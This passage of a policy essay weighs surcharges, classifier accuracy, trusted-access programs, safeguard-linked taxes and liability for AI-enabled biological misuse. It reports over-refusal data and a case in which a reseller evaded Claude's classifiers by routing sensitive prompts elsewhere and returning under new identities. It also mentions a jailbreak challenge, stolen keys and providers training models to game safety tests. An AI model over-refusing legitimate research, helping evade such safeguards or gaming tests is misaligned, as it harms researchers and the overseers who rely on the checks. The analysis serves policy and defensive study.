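A surcharge makes more sense when the people causing harm are more sensitive to price than other flagged users. That may be true of scammers with thin margins, but their schemes are far less harmful than catastrophic misuse.

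Providers can also respond to risky queries with slower or worse answers instead of higher prices. When a classifier flags a biology question to Claude Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 5, a weaker model, so the user gets a worse answer instead of a refusal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists an experimental method called tar pitting, in which a provider secretly slows down a suspicious user or gives that user less helpful answers. An attacker can't escape this just by spending more, but a weapons program that expects to take years can tolerate delays. A secretly wrong answer could also badly mislead an honest scientist.

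### How well classifiers recognize dangerous biology

The assumed 90% detection rate and 0.1% false alarm rate look optimistic compared with several published tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether Beam, a language model, would refuse 398 high-risk biology requests and answer 144 harmless ones. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests, the second-best result among 13 models, and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones.

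LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tests six freely available classifiers on 33 disguised threats and 40 legitimate research tasks. Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats. Nemotron accepted 88% of the legitimate tasks but caught few threats.

| | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Likelihood ratio | Harmless refusals per dangerous one, if one query in 10 million is dangerous |
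|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed classifier | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 11,000 |
| Beam | 64.6% | 2.8% | 23 | 430,000 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% | 1.4 | 7.2 million |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% | 0.75 | 13 million |

The last column overstates how often Beam would refuse harmless queries in everyday traffic, because the testers chose harmless requests that sound alarming. If only one query in 1,000 resembles those requests, and Beam never refuses the rest, it would refuse about 430 harmless queries for each dangerous one. But nearly all of those refusals would affect people who study or work in biology, so the false-alarm rate can be very low across all users and still be high for a single profession.

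A likelihood ratio below 1 means that a flagged query is less likely to be dangerous than an unflagged one. Nemotron wasn't the only system with this problem. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of an AI model and the software that runs it as an agent on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the fictional ones, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often.

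One of the concealed hazards was a plain request to produce a protein, which the model could identify as a toxin by inspecting the attached file. A routine task was a request for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which someone developing an antivenom might need. Filters that react to the word "toxin" are likely to misclassify both requests. A surcharge on the requests they flag would then fall on the antivenom researcher and miss the person hiding a toxin.

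The test was deliberately difficult for simple filters, because its routine tasks were full of worrying vocabulary and its hazardous tasks contained almost none. It is therefore better evidence about a skilled attacker than about a novice who asks openly for anthrax.

Most refusals came from filters that providers apply before the model does any work. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, while the model itself declined only 4%. When Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge the tasks instead of carrying them out, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the concealed hazards, up from 13%. Letting models reason about the biology may help, but the filters blocked so many requests that the researchers had few such judgments to examine.

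LatchBio found that correct flags were often assigned to the wrong category. Llama Guard 4's relevant weapons category flagged legitimate research 34 times and threats three times. The model flagged most of the threats under "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because they contained scripts or data files. A government that taxed flags by category would therefore rely on labels that are often wrong.

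### Why accuracy does not solve dual use

Better classifiers could stop flagging questions just because they name a disease, but they could not distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapons scientist who sends the same text. A classifier that reads only the question has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 for that pair, however well its developers train it.

Anthropic similarly concluded in September 2026 that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities is through programs for trusted users. It had investigated two scientists who were redesigning venoms and toxins in state-supported programs, mostly with stated medical aims. Its biology classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, but these were experts working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Botulinum toxin, for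 example, which several countries tried to turn into a weapon, is now used in tiny amounts to treat migraines. Because nobody can reliably identify intent in such technical work, Anthropic writes, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm".

This claim applies to work with two plausible purposes, but classifiers are still useful where the content itself is the problem. Anthropic's classifier blocked every exchange in which someone sought help with a grant application for making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The company wants filters for the most dangerous content and customer checks for the rest.

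### How trusted access worked in 2026

Anthropic was already exempting some customers from its classifiers in 2025. Its staff manually checked each customer's legitimacy, information security and compliance with company policies, according to the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

These exemptions became more important in 2026, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic said that starting with a very broad classifier let everyone else use the model weeks or months sooner. In August it narrowed the classifier, and the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to students, patients and doctors. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use it for their work.

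Approved scientists can use less restricted models through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organizations can use, is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. Verification therefore removes restrictions but does not provide a smarter model. In return, Anthropic by default keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days to check for misuse.

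OpenAI has separate access programs for its main models and for GPT-Rosalind, which it built for life science research. To get broader use of the main models, an organization fills in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, proves its identity, and describes research that fits its mission. The terms also call for regular reviews of who has access and a named person who watches for insider threats. The organization must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and OpenAI can end access at any time without a refund. OpenAI's *Request access* limits the GPT-Rosalind preview to eligible institutions.

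Even an imperfect identity check can help a great deal, because it adds information that the query doesn't contain. In the earlier example of 900 dangerous and 10 million harmless flagged queries, suppose a check admits the people behind 95% of the harmless queries and 5% of the dangerous ones. The admitted group then has about 211,000 harmless queries for each dangerous one, and the expected harm of answering a query falls from $90 to less than $5. The rest have 585 harmless queries for each dangerous one, and the expected harm is about $1,700. The provider can then answer the first group and refuse the second.

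The 5% figure would be hard to achieve against a government program, whose scientists may have real degrees, a real laboratory and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. If the check admitted half of the dangerous queries, the expected harm of answering an approved customer would be $47, ten times as much as at 5%. Trusted access should therefore be better at stopping people without a credible institution than the well-funded groups that Anthropic worries about most.

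### What the checks cost researchers

Vetted researchers do not seem to pay much for access. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that OpenAI covers the access costs of selected developers working on biodefense. A surcharge on sensitive use would instead raise costs for such users.

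The larger burdens are paperwork, surveillance and exclusion. Suppose an application takes 40 hours of staff time at $75 an hour, or $3,000. That comes to 3 cents per query for a laboratory that sends 100,000 queries in the first year, and $10 per query for a small group that sends 300. A large drug company already has people who review access and watch for insider threats, but a three-person startup would have to create those procedures. An independent scientist with no organization can't meet the affiliation requirement.

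OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which says its ordinary safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" and offers relief only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a program for life scientists that the company was developing with the US government. As the first participants enrolled, other biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus-class models.

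Average scores can hide how much safeguards affect a particular researcher. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. A loss of 0.7 percentage points is trivial for science as a whole, but a virologist would lose much more if the safeguards interfered with most of their questions.

### How people get around the checks

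The chikungunya case shows how a determined reseller can weaken access rules. The grant application came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. Its developers modified the platform to send sensitive questions to other companies' models that were less likely to refuse them. They also wrote a test that failed if a prompt Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days under new identities.

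If one company restricts access, dangerous users can move to the company with the weakest rules. This does more harm if that company has an equally good model and never investigates anyone, and less if its model is much worse at biology.

Trusted accounts also become attractive to thieves. Anthropic hired outside firms in 2025 to look for leaked keys, particularly those belonging to customers exempt from its classifiers. A thief with such a key would get free usage and fewer restrictions. OpenAI's requirements on insider threats and rapid reporting are a reasonable response, though they depend on the customer noticing the theft.

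### Higher tax rates for sensitive uses

A government could try to price risk more precisely than a uniform tax does and leave more people free to use AI than a ban would. The ways of doing this differ in what information someone needs to have.

| Instrument | Who must know what | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted access | The provider must know each applicant's identity and purpose | Applicants, and researchers who can't qualify |
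| Higher tax on sensitive capabilities | The tax authority must know which capabilities are dangerous and who uses them | Professionals in those fields |
| Higher tax on unverified accounts | The provider must know who its customers are | People who can't or won't prove their identity |
| Provider tax linked to safeguards | Independent testers must know how often each provider's safeguards fail | Providers with weak safeguards, and their customers |
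| Liability for harm | A court must know whose model contributed to the harm | Providers up to the limit of their assets, then victims |

Where trusted access exists, a higher tax rate on the most dangerous biology and hacking capabilities would fall mostly on people who have passed a check, such as vaccine researchers and security teams. An attacker with a stolen key would pay nothing. Taxing the whole model would not fix this. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, so the tax would also fall on Fable users, most of whom do nothing that involves biology.

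A higher tax rate for unverified accounts targets a trait that may have more to do with misuse than usage volume does. But people planning a serious attack would pay it, as they would a uniform tax. Scammers might create false identities to avoid the surcharge, while a journalist or stalking victim with good reasons for anonymity would have to pay it.

The surcharge could still help by persuading ordinary customers to verify themselves, which would leave fewer accounts for investigators to examine. A provider could get the same result by offering verified customers higher usage limits. For dangerous biology, it could require verification, since an anonymous attacker who pays extra is just as dangerous.

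### Tax rates that depend on tested safeguards

The government could instead tax each provider according to how often its safeguards fail in tests, so nobody would have to identify dangerous users.

For example, provider A, the hypothetical company whose safeguards fail 1% of the time, has 100 successful misuses a year among a trillion queries. If each misuse causes $1 million of expected harm, A should pay $100 million a year, or 0.01 cents per query. Provider B, the other hypothetical company, has safeguards that fail 50% of the time and 500 successful misuses a year among 100 billion queries, so it should pay $500 million, or 0.5 cents per query. B would save $490 million a year by cutting its failure rate to 1%.

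Safeguards can also impose a much larger cost on attackers than a usage tax does. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an early version of Anthropic's classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. At $50 an hour, 50 hours of work costs $2,500, while a 10% tax would add only $16.80 to the cost of the simulated company break-in. Nearly all of the cost of the extra work falls on people trying to defeat the safeguards.

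However, a tax rate must be based on a reliable number, and the number of hours needed to defeat a classifier can fall suddenly once somebody publishes a method. Using the method may still take work, since even participants who had answered seven questions took at least three hours on the last. Anthropic could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, so an annual test might miss both the weakness and the repair. The company also warned that its deployed classifiers might be easier to defeat than those in the challenge. It had less protection against threats for which a small amount of guidance is enough.

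Small tests would lead to disputes. With 398 dangerous requests, the number in Beam's test, a provider with a 1% failure rate would expect about four failures and one with a 0.5% rate would expect two, so chance could easily make the safer provider score worse. The difference between those rates would be worth $50 million in tax to Provider A, giving it a strong reason to spend money on lawyers or on training a model to pass the test.

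A tax on failed refusals alone would also reward a provider for refusing everything. At launch, Fable 5 might have earned a large discount for biology while being almost useless to biologists. So the test must also measure wrongful refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses groups of three prompts that describe the same task but differ in the biological target and its regulatory risk, which can show whether a model is responding to the danger or only to the wording.

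Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum warns that safeguards on commercial models may eventually become obsolete if other developers release equally capable models without them. Faivre and Cen caution that a badly designed tax can leave loopholes that lead to even more harmful activity. If the tax made well-protected services more expensive, or made providers refuse more requests, some users would switch to models that nobody monitors.

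For the most severe risks, a minimum standard is safer than a tax alone, because a provider might find it more profitable to pay $500 million a year in tax than to delay a popular model. A government could require every provider to meet a basic level of protection and use the tax to reward improvements beyond it.

### Liability for harm

Liability does not require identifying dangerous queries in advance. People who suffer harm sue afterward, and the prospect of paying them gives a company a reason to be careful. The company can decide whether to improve its classifiers, check its customers or withhold a feature.

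The economist Steven Shavell compared legal liability with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay for the harm, whether that party is likely to face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability for AI misuse has two advantages over regulation. Providers know far more than officials do about their own models, customers and safeguards. Liability can also be cheaper to run, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while regulators must also supervise companies that never cause harm.

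AI providers may escape lawsuits for harm they contribute to, which is a reason to prefer regulation over liability. An attacker may build a weapon using hundreds of ordinary-looking answers from several companies, and investigators may never discover that the attacker used AI. If victims can prove a provider's involvement in only one case out of five, the provider expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm it contributes to. Even with complete records, the provider could argue that the attacker would have found the same information elsewhere, and a court would have to estimate how much the AI's answers helped.

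A provider can pass some of the liability to its customers. OpenAI requires organizations in its biology program to cover third-party claims if someone uses their access in violation of the terms, except for government bodies that can't legally agree to this. The clause gives a university a good reason to watch its own laboratory, which it can do much better than OpenAI can, although no university could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

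### Harms larger than a company's assets

Limited ability to pay, which Shavell points out, is the most serious problem for liability when the harm is catastrophic. Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance each year of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only $20 million a year.

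Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and halves the risk. It prevents $500 million of expected harm but saves the company only $10 million in liability. A company that cares only about profit would not buy it.

Compulsory insurance would help if the insurer inspected safeguards and charged careless companies more. A policy covering $100 billion would raise the expected payout to $100 million a year, so the safeguard would save $50 million, which is still half its cost. Insurers may be unwilling to cover anything close to $1 trillion.

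Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a way around this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He favors strict liability for advanced AI, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Under the more common negligence rule, victims have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, which is hard when nobody knows how to make such a system safe.

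Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages in smaller cases when the same conduct created a risk of an uninsurable disaster. The company would then pay for part of that risk while it still had money. In the example, $980 million of the yearly expected harm is beyond the company's ability to pay. If its models also cause ten smaller incidents a year, each with $10 million of damage, a court could add $98 million to each award. A safeguard that halved both the incidents and the risk of disaster would then save the company $550 million a year, equal to the expected harm it prevents, so the company would be willing to pay $100 million for it.

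This works only if small incidents and disasters have the same causes, so it probably suits accidents by AI agents better than deliberate misuse. An agent that breaks into the wrong company leaves a victim who can sue, and the case gives a court some evidence about worse accidents. The worst misuse may come without such a warning. If police arrest a would-be poisoner after a chatbot has provided all the help needed, nobody has suffered an injury to sue over. Even with a victim, the court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened, and a tenfold error would change the award about tenfold.
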